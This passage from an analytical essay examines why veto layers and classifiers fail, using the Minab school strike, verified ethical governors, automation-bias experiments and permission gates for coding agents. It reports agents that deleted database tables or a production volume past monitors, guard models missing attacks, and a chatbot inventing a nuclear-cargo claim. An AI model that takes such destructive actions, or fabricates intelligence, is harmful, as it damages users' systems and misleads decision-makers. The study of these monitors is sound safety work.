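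Old imagery is also part of the explanation, but the images' age alone doesn't explain the mistake. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. Those images would date from about 2019, yet a commercial image from 2018 already showed the pitch and the play markings. Either the officials' images were less clear or taken at the wrong angle, or nobody examined them with a school in mind.

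Records go wrong with time even if analysts make no errors when they create them. If a fraction $r$ of military sites pass to civilian use each year and nobody updates the records, the share of labels that are false after $t$ years is

$$1 - (1-r)^t.$$

If 0.2% of labels became false each year (an invented rate), about 2% of ten-year-old labels would be false. In a list of 1,000 targets with labels that old, about 20 labels would be false. If someone had checked every label within the past year, at most two would be. An army that tested each label only on the day it was entered would find no errors in either case.

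Counts of the dead at Minab differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's final total of 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Two early reports gave higher totals. NHPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 dead, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175.

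Sources disagree about what the number 168 counts. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives it as the minimum total. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says Iranian state media counted 168 children and another 14 teachers. Somebody may have confused the total with the number of children.

### The checks before the strike

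The US military had a rule that should have protected the school, but the rule applied to the site's recorded identity, and the site was recorded as a naval facility. Military experts quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. Military lawyers also scrutinise that list.

Other checks could have brought in new evidence:

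| Check | Evidence it could use | What happened at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Legal scrutiny of the target list | The description in the list | The list described a Guards facility |
| Warnings to re-verify old intelligence | The age of the record | Officials ignored them, according to CNN's sources |
| Optional vetting of the intelligence | The sources behind the label | It is unclear whether Central Command asked for it |
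| Review in the last 24 to 48 hours | Current images, with a computer comparison if a reviewer noticed an anomaly | It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison |
| Review by a civilian-harm team | A map of civilian life around the target | No team member reviewed the site |

The first check depended entirely on the stored label. More lawyers would not have helped if they all received the same description, just as a second filter adds nothing if it misses the same actions as the first. The other four checks were useful because they could use information other than the label, but the available reports suggest that planners bypassed at least two of them.

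The New Arab relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". Such an alert can work from the date of the intelligence alone, without recognising a school, so it is one of the few checks that can work when the correct label has changed but the record hasn't. It offers no protection, however, if planners can dismiss it without looking at the site again.

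Planners were short of time and staff. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. If each review took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take one person more than 12 working weeks and ten people just over a week. Commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning, so the cuts were not the only reason it didn't review the school.

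The team might not have saved the school. Its reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times report leaves open whether they would have raised doubts about the site. A reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing the playground in a recent image, but not by checking the site against the main database.

No-strike lists, on which armed forces record schools, hospitals and other protected places, have the same weakness. A no-strike check compares a proposed target with the list and blocks the attack if there is a match. The check is default-allow, so a school that nobody has added to the list passes. If analysts compile the no-strike list from the same intelligence as the target list, a site wrongly recorded as military will usually be missing from the no-strike list too, so the check will not catch the error.

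### Human error, Maven or both

All these accounts agree that the stored label was out of date. They differ over why nobody corrected it and how much software contributed.

In their first explanations, officials played down the role of technology. The New York Times (2026) reported in March 2026 that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they saw as probably a common human mistake of wartime. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, went further and blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. The base was a fixed site on a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. In the sources' account, analysts overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to add this information to the database.

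Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because it can take in far more information than people. That is plausible for a system that searches the web, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, but less so for one that looks only at images. In Vals AI's test, several models marked the school as a target in pictures taken long after the wall went up.

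The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a larger role for software. They agreed that the intelligence was outdated but said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence behind each target. Maven did not flag these problems for Minab. It took in the site with its old label and included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials could not explain why the staff expected Maven to catch such errors.

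A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company isn't responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, and that users often come to expect things of such tools that the contracts don't promise.

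Palantir's defence and the officials' criticism are compatible. The company may have had no duty to detect a false label, while staff behaved as if the software would detect one. Palantir has since added a function to look for such inconsistencies, which suggests that the earlier version either didn't check for them or did so poorly. The contract affects who is responsible, but the strike was less safe because each side left the check to the other.

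CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. In one, the targeting platform repeatedly warned officials about old intelligence and people overrode it, while in the other, staff were waiting for a warning from Maven that never came. Both could be true if the warnings covered only the age of the records and the staff expected Maven to notice contradictions, or if different people used different tools, but the published reports don't settle this.

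Reports also differ on what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and Albergotti describes it as summarising documents. None of these reports traces the choice of the school to Claude.

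The human failure came first and was necessary for the strike, because Maven would have had no reason to recommend the school without the false label. But Maven also contributed by letting planners approve targets much faster than before, which left less time for anyone to discover old mistakes. Better software might have caught the error, but only if it received evidence beyond the main database. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, but it is unclear whether they included the analyst's note.

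Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than Albergotti's and spoke six months later, so their account of what investigators found deserves more weight. But they were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their account while the Pentagon's report is unreleased. Palantir has an obvious interest in its denial.

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this went beyond negligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors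 cause the Minab school strike*.

The Pentagon's own findings remained secret in mid-October. Its inquiry is an administrative investigation that can lead to disciplinary action, according to Reuters (2026). Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The full report could establish whether Central Command vetted the target, which warnings appeared on whose screens, and who decided to strike without checking the site again.

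## False confidence in a correct veto

Before the strike on the Minab school, some staff at US Central Command relied on Maven to flag stale records, which it didn't do. They had more confidence in the software than anyone's measurements supported. People can easily make the same mistake about a veto layer, because its rule is short and engineers can show that the software follows it. But that is only one of three claims that people may have in mind when they call a veto layer "correct":

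| Claim | What could support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is the right rule | Legal and moral argument | Whether the software follows the rule |
| The software applies the rule correctly | Tests, or a mathematical proof | Whether the description it reads is true |
| The system prevents the harm | Measurements of the whole system in use | Whether the results will hold when conditions change |

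Even showing that the rule is the right one is hard. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, see no obvious way to implement the human understanding of ethical behaviour in computers. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) treats the question of which properties an ethical machine should have as open. Scharre reads the laws of war as having allowed his team to shoot a girl of five or six, so a weapon that followed those laws perfectly might still do something monstrous.

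### What a proof covers

Suppose engineers prove that a weapon never fires at anyone labelled a civilian. If $L(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to person $x$, they have proved that

$$\text{for every } x:\quad L(x) = \text{civilian} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the weapon does not fire at } x.$$

A press release might shorten this to "the weapon does not fire at civilians". But that is a different statement, about the person's actual class $C(x)$:

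$$\text{for every } x:\quad C(x) = \text{civilian} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the weapon does not fire at } x.$$

Engineers who have proved that a weapon never fires at anyone labelled "civilian" would still have to show that every civilian receives that label before they could conclude that it never fires at civilians. If the classifier labels a farmer "combatant" and the weapon kills him, the proved statement is still true. It would be true even if the classifier labelled everyone a combatant and the weapon fired at everyone it detected.

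The proof is still useful because it rules out programming mistakes that would make the weapon fire despite a correct label. It also means that the chance of firing at a given civilian can't exceed the classifier's miss rate. But if nobody has measured the miss rate, the proof sets no useful limit on that chance.

### A verified governor on 25 squares

Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists then at the University of Liverpool, have worked on proving that machines make ethical choices as intended. With the roboticist Alan Winfield, they built and verified a small ethical governor, described in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). Its central part, called a consequence engine, simulates each action open to the robot, scores the predicted outcomes for every person and robot involved, and removes the actions that are worse than others for humans. The robot then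 chooses from the remaining actions.

Dennis and colleagues' test world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could save a human by getting in the way. The team used model checking, in which a program searches every possible run of another program for one that breaks a stated property.

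They proved that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that the human has fallen into the hole. The property held for both humans, yet the second human fell in with a probability of about 72%. Whenever that human was in danger, the hole lay between them and the robot, so the robot never had a safe path and the proof didn't apply.

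This happened even though the robot's perception was perfect. The simulation calculated whether a human was in danger and passed the result directly to the robot, so there was no camera to introduce errors. If a real robot failed to detect someone walking towards a hole, it would never form the belief that the person was in danger, and the proved property would still hold even if the person fell in.

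Dennis and colleagues also verified the engine on its own. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any selection of four bad outcomes, giving 65,536 combinations. In every combination, the engine selected an action predicted to put a human in the hole only when all the other actions were predicted to do the same. This exhaustive check is strong evidence that the engine follows its order of priorities. But the outcomes are predictions, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator limits what any such system can do. They also assume that somebody else has chosen the right priorities.

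Winfield had earlier tested a similar engine on small physical robots, with other robots standing in for the humans. When one "human" was in danger, the robot diverted it every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Those figures measure how often the robot prevented harm under particular conditions, which the proofs about its beliefs don't measure.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

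Software that has been proved correct can still fail because of errors outside the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that coordinate work across several computers. The developers had proved these systems correct with machine-checked proofs, but the researchers still found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers.

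The location of the bugs matters more than their number. According to passages quoted in Faria (2017), *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs were where verified parts met other parts: in the specification, the auxiliary tools, and the shim layer, a thin layer of code between the verified program and the rest of the computer. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they looked specifically for them during a project that took more than eight months. The MIT course handout *Study of correctness of verified systems* explains that such systems rely on wrong assumptions about their unverified parts, and that a specification may guarantee too little or too much.

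The proofs therefore held, and the failures came from what they did not cover. A verified governor can fail in the same way if the perceptual system passes it a wrong label. But a programmer who finds a bug in a shim layer can fix it permanently, whereas a vision model that mislabels one civilian in 100 has no single faulty line to correct.

### Putting error rates into the proof

Engineers can measure how often perception is wrong, rather than assume it is right, and use the error rates to calculate the probability that the whole system fails. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) does this with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each true class. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) applies a similar method to an experimental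 Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways.

In that system, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is heading. A simple controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within eight metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answers. For the aircraft's heading, the error rates were:

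| Actual heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for the distance from the line and used both tables in place of the camera and the network. A model checker then combined the tables with the controller's rules and the aircraft's movements to calculate the chance of breaking each limit.

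The published tables are simple enough to work through two steps by hand. An aircraft on the centre line and heading straight should carry on, but there is about a 27% chance that a wrong estimate makes the controller turn it right. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and heading right, so it should turn left. There is about a 3.7% chance that another wrong estimate makes the controller turn it right again, which takes it past 35 degrees. The chance of both mistakes is

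$$0.266 \times 0.037 \approx 0.01.$$

With perfect perception, the chance would be zero. The controller follows its rules correctly at both steps, so the whole 1% comes from TaxiNet's errors.

The researchers also tested a guard that checks for patterns inside the network that are associated with bad estimates. About 82% of the images passed. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it stops. The same calculation gives about 0.4% when it uses the error rates for images that passed.

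These probabilities are accurate only if the tables are. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images from their industrial partner are representative of those the system will process, and will remain so. When they calculated confidence intervals, they also had to leave out errors that never occurred in their data. TaxiNet never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but a true rate of up to about 0.14% would be consistent with that. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) improves on the method by building a separate table for each environment condition, but this doesn't cover conditions that nobody has thought to test.

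For a weapon, the same approach would replace "never fires at anyone labelled a civilian" with a less comforting number. Suppose the weapon fires at everyone its classifier labels a combatant, and the classifier gives that label to a share $m$ of civilians. If its errors are independent, the chance that it fires at one or more of $n$ civilians is

$$1 - (1-m)^n.$$

The chance of misclassifying at least one civilian in a mission that encounters 1,000 of them is 63% if the miss rate is one in 1,000 and the errors are independent. If the errors tend to occur together, for instance because of fog, fewer missions will go wrong, but more civilians will die in each one that does.

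### How much people rely on the machine

People can trust a veto layer too much even if they read its proof correctly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely on AI-enabled aids more than their reliability justifies. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). A veto layer's misses make errors of omission more likely, because the layer lets the prohibited action through without a warning.

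Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The probability of changing an answer after the AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

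The pattern is real, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Some of the advice was right, and the average participant had little to lose by taking it, having identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly when guessing would have averaged 2.5.

A follow-up separated good advice from bad. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, the results were:

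| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. They think military education may explain the difference, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after the arrival of ChatGPT. The cadets were also much better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice aircraft right compared with the public's 52%. The estimates adjust for this, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill.

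The researchers also told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the tested adviser and 4.6% with the one still being tested. In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, describing an AI adviser as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by only about two percentage points.

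Kahn and colleagues decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how the system was described, so the reassuring description was no guide to accuracy. It still nearly doubled how often cadets changed their minds. The researchers see this as well-judged trust, and outside a laboratory it usually is sensible to give more weight to a system that has passed its tests. Describing a veto layer as "formally verified" might similarly make people change their minds more often, although neither experiment tested that.

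Neither experiment tested errors of omission, a limitation that Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in their own. The gap is large because a reviewer behind a veto layer mostly sees actions that the layer has allowed. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a classifier could therefore make its human reviewer worse at catching its misses. In an invented example, a veto layer's miss rate falls from 4% to 2%, but the share of misses that the reviewer catches falls from 60% to 10%. The share of prohibited actions that get past both then rises from 1.6% to 1.8%, although it takes a very large loss of attention to cancel the classifier's improvement.

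Other experiments come closer to the decision to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them at random. People seem more resistant on moral questions. The field study *Robots in the moral loop* gave participants advice on military dilemmas. Among those advised by a robot, one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and none mentioned following the advice blindly.

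What people write about their own reasoning is weak evidence of how they decide. But the two results may both be right, if people defer to a machine about what is in front of them and rely on their own judgment about what to do. They would then scrutinise a veto layer's rule but accept its classification, even though a correct rule fails when the classification is wrong.

### The Patriot crew's minute

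In 2003, a Patriot battery misclassified an RAF Tornado as a missile, and its crew shot the aircraft down, killing two airmen. The crew had applied their rules correctly, but the RAF's Board of Inquiry thought those rules were too weak.

The inquiry also helps explain why nobody questioned the classification. According to the Ministry of Defence, the army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew had about a minute to decide. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the Board thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

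The Patriot crew had little reason to doubt the system and almost nothing to check it against. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between an operator who trusts a system too much and an organisation whose procedures require too much trust. The Patriot case looks more like the organisation's mistake, and connecting the crew to headquarters would probably have helped more than warning them about automation bias.

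The RAF's procedures for aircraft with broken transponders failed in much the same way, because the aircrew could use them only if they knew about the fault. The transponder had passed its check before the engines started, and some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a transponder check with a controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. Both measures improve the information those procedures depend on without changing the procedures themselves.

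Training crews to distrust their systems would also be dangerous. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Does a veto layer encourage riskier use?

People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected, as when a driver with good brakes follows the next car more closely. This effect, called risk compensation, is the basis of a serious objection to veto layers. A commander might send an armed robot into a town instead of a trench line because the robot has a governor, or a developer might give an agent access to a live database because a gate checks its commands. The veto layer could then block many prohibited actions and still leave people worse off.

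Whether it does is a matter of arithmetic. Let $n$ be the number of prohibited actions that someone or something proposes, $m$ the share that get through, and $h$ the average harm each one does. With 0 for the time before the veto layer and 1 for the time after, the layer increases the harm from prohibited actions if

$$n_1 m_1 h_1 > n_0 m_0 h_0.$$

If the actions are no more harmful than before, the number of them would have to grow by a factor of $m_0/m_1$ to cancel the benefit. That factor depends on what the veto layer replaces:

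| Veto layer's miss rate | Break-even growth if there was no check before | Break-even growth if it replaces a reviewer who missed half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 10 times |
| 17% | 5.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 81% | 1.2 times | None: already worse |

The last two miss rates are for Claude Code's gate on everyday overreach and on AmPermBench's deliberately ambiguous requests. So the charge of false confidence is weak against a good veto layer added to an existing system, but it is strong when the layer is poor or replaces careful review.

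To test properly whether a verified veto layer gives teams false confidence, researchers would need to count the prohibited actions that teams attempt, grade their severity and record how many get through. They could assign the layer to some teams at random and leave the others without one. They could then tell half of the teams with the layer what its measured miss rate is, and tell the other half only that its rule has been verified. If the second group took more risks, that would be direct evidence of false confidence.

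Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether veto layers lead people to attempt more dangerous things. If attempts at prohibited actions rose by 25%, as pull requests did among companies' auto-mode users, the increase would roughly cancel the benefit of a gate that misses 81% of them. But pull requests are a poor stand-in for prohibited actions, and the figure doesn't show whether users gave their agents riskier work. The experiments on automation bias show that reassurance can change how much people rely on advice, but they don't show whether it makes people take more risks. Risk compensation is therefore a plausible worry about veto layers, with little evidence for or against it.

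An imperfect check still prevents some harm, as long as it doesn't replace something better and people don't change their behaviour because of it. Even a gate that misses 81% of prohibited actions stops the other 19%. An organisation can keep this benefit by not taking new risks because it has the check. For example, a company that adds a gate to its coding agent can still withhold the password to its live database.

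That reply is harder to use for an armed robot, because the governor is part of the case for deploying the robot at all. Arkin doesn't propose deploying the same robot without one, so the realistic alternative is a soldier, a remote operator or no attack. Comparing the robot with and without a governor would therefore overstate the governor's benefit. If the robot kills a farmer it has classified as a combatant, and the alternative was no attack, the other attacks its governor blocked don't offset that death, because nobody would have proposed them without the robot.

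## Ways to depend less on one classifier

A veto layer inherits its classifier's errors because its verdict depends only on the description it receives, and the classifier sometimes describes a prohibited case exactly as it would a permitted one. Changing either condition can stop misses that a better rule would not. Engineers can send doubtful cases to another check, collect better evidence, or consult a second source. They can also limit where a weapon can fire or what an agent can do, so that the system relies less on judgments of status or intent.

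### Referring uncertain cases

A classifier can abstain and pass the case to a person or a slower model. The final verdict then depends on more than the first description, but only in the cases the classifier refers, and only if the reviewer has other information. Arkin's robot does something similar by manoeuvring for a better look when its certainty about a target is below the threshold.

To decide which cases to refer, a designer can extend the cost rule for misses and false alarms. If $p$ is the probability that an action is prohibited, $C_{\text{review}}$ is the cost of a review and the reviewer is always right, referral is the cheapest choice when

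$$\min\big(p\,C_{\text{miss}},\ (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}\big) > C_{\text{review}}.$$

If we assign a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a miss and 0.2 to a review, the system should allow actions with less than a 0.2% chance of being prohibited, block those with more than an 80% chance, and refer the rest for review.

A confident mistake falls outside that range. If the classifier gives a prohibited deletion a 0.1% chance of being prohibited, the system allows it without sending it to a reviewer. The Minab strike had this problem. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Pentagon investigators found high confidence in the site's military classification at every stage of targeting. A rule that referred only doubtful targets would not have sent the school for review.

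Claude Code's auto mode also has a form of referral, since it goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. Only blocks trigger this, so if the classifier confidently allows a series of unauthorised actions, the user gets no extra prompts.

### Predicting when a guard model is wrong

If a classifier is overconfident, its own score is a poor guide to which cases need a review. A second model can instead estimate whether the first one's verdict is right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tested this idea for services whose privacy rules stop staff from reading users' messages. The three researchers work at Microsoft and published their results in October. Their correctness model receives a text $x$ and the guard's verdict $\hat{y}$, and estimates

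$$P(y = \hat{y} \mid x, \hat{y}),$$

where $y$ is the right label. It needs no access to the guard's internal workings.

The test used 13 public datasets. Each time, the researchers trained the correctness model on 12 of them and tested it on the one left out, to imitate a kind of traffic it had never met. In the strongest version overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged the verdicts after reading ten labelled examples. The averages across the 13 datasets were:

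| Guard model | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong verdicts the correctness model flagged | Flagged verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 42% | 70% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard | 32% | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 31% | 62% | 74% |

The guards did badly partly because many of the datasets contain deliberate attacks, so these aren't their error rates on ordinary requests. A model can find most of a guard's mistakes on unfamiliar data, but it still left 30% to 39% of them unflagged. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between datasets. Compared with trusting Qwen3Guard, this version was more accurate on only six of the 13 datasets.

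How much a referral helps also depends on the reviewer. Let $e$ be the share of verdicts that are wrong, $r$ the share of those that the system refers, and $q$ the share of referred mistakes that the reviewer corrects. If the reviewer never spoils a right verdict, the share still wrong afterwards is

$$e\,(1 - rq).$$

With GPT-OSS-Safeguard's figures, a perfect reviewer would cut wrong verdicts from 31% to about 12%. A reviewer who corrected half of the referred mistakes would cut them to about 21%. One who corrected only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Claude Code, would cut them to about 28%. Faulkner and colleagues suggest using a stronger automated evaluator as the reviewer, which would comply with the privacy rules but may make some of the same mistakes as the first guard.

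Faulkner and colleagues also trained smaller models that give a probability for each verdict, so that an operator can choose how many to refer. To keep the error rate among accepted verdicts to 10%, the system could accept only about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts. Out of 1,000 verdicts, it would refer 640 and accept 360, of which 36 would still be wrong. An operator would find even this hard to reproduce, because the researchers found the 10% point using the test labels, which an operator doesn't have. The probabilities were also poorly calibrated on new datasets, with an average gap of at least 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

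Stricter privacy makes wrong verdicts even harder to catch. When the correctness model received only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each text, it flagged 14% to 29% of the wrong verdicts.

### What the reviewer reads

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the Minab target, according to The New Indian Express, but they started from the same false label.

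In another recent case, a review caught a false report because analysts went back to the source. ČT24's *Americká armáda už masivně využívá AI. A chybuje*, which relays a CNN report, describes an analyst who gave a chatbot details from a cargo manifest. The chatbot produced the claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying material for nuclear weapons to Iran. A second AI tool put the claim into the format of a military report, which made it look more official without testing it. American fighter jets were already in the air when senior officers cancelled the operation, because analysts had checked the original intelligence and found the report completely false.

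### Running a command before approving it

The other cause of inherited errors is that a prohibited case and a permitted one can have the same description, and better evidence can distinguish them. For example, if the text of a command like "make clean" doesn't show what it will delete, a gate can run it in a sandbox to check.

Wu and colleagues built a gate called Caper to do this. It handles each shell command in five steps:

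1. It saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command reads and changes, what it prints and where it tries to connect.
3. It condenses the record into a report, typically 0.9 kilobytes long instead of 62.5.
4. A language model reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether to allow the command.
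5. If the answer is yes, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the user asked for a database migration with the command "make migrate". The project's migration script was sound, but the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. Caper's report recorded that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which completed the migration without deleting the tables.

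This was one of the 102 dangerous tasks on which the same researchers tested auto mode. The results for those tasks and their safe twins were:

| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 7.8% | 1.0% |
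| Caper's approver without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's approver with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |

The comparison between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code is fair in that both used the same agent and the same approver model (neither of them Anthropic's), though Caper's approver had different instructions. The last three rows isolate the effect of the evidence better because they vary only what the approver reads. Without the report, the approver could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. Asking the model to predict the effects from the project's files reduced harm further but did not reduce false alarms, because the approver's assessments remained uncertain.

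These results closely fit the total-variation bound. A dangerous task and its twin have the same request and command, so the total-variation distance between them is zero for any gate that reads only those. TS-Guard, one of the guard models in the study, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the twins. Caper blocked it in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the twins. The difference between a gate's two block rates cannot exceed the distance in the evidence it reads, so these figures suggest a distance of roughly 0.83 or more for Caper's evidence.

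The approver still has to understand the report. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, the report cut its false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. That increase is only eight tasks and may be due to chance. There was no sign that the report helped the weaker model catch more harm.

Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, a set of 682 tasks that another team wrote. The harm rate was 19.7% when nothing checked the agent, 14.8% with auto mode, 10.0% with Caper inside Claude Code, and 6.7% with Caper in the researchers' own software. About two-fifths of the SABER tasks involve planted instructions, so the set mixes honest mistakes with attacks. Each system ran each task only once. On the 102 dangerous tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Caper's 7.8% is about 4% to 15%.

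### What a sandbox leaves out

Some effects never appear in the report. A sandbox can undo changes to its own files but cannot recall a message sent to another company's server, so Caper switches the network off. If PocketOS's agent had worked behind such a gate, its request to delete the storage volume would have appeared as a failed connection. Wu and colleagues propose a proxy that records requests and returns placeholder replies. With that proxy, the approver would have seen the deletion request, but still would not have learned that the volume held the production database.

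Delayed effects are a similar problem. If a command schedules a clean-up for midnight, the report can include the new schedule but not the files it will delete. Caper also examines only shell commands and leaves file edits to other checks, although edits caused many of auto mode's misses on AmPermBench.

Most importantly, the report describes what a command does, not what the user permitted. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", a perfect report will list the branches the command deletes, but the approver still has to decide whether the user meant those. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March were errors in judging what the user had permitted.

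Auto mode now uses some evidence about the state of a project. Anthropic says that before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as "git reset --hard", the classifier receives the repository's current status, which shows what the command would erase. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, because the same push can be routine to one destination and a leak to another. The published test of this extra context used deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show how much the context reduces ordinary mistakes.

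### New checks on targets after Minab

A second source of information can also separate cases that look alike in the first, if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

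Whether these checks would have saved the school depends on which data they used. An AI check that read only the main target database would have reviewed the same label again. It might have flagged the entry as old, but nothing in the entry would have pointed to a school. The analyst's 2019 note, commercial satellite images and the public web could each have exposed the mistake. The web was probably the easiest to search. A Reuters investigation cited by Livingstone found that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

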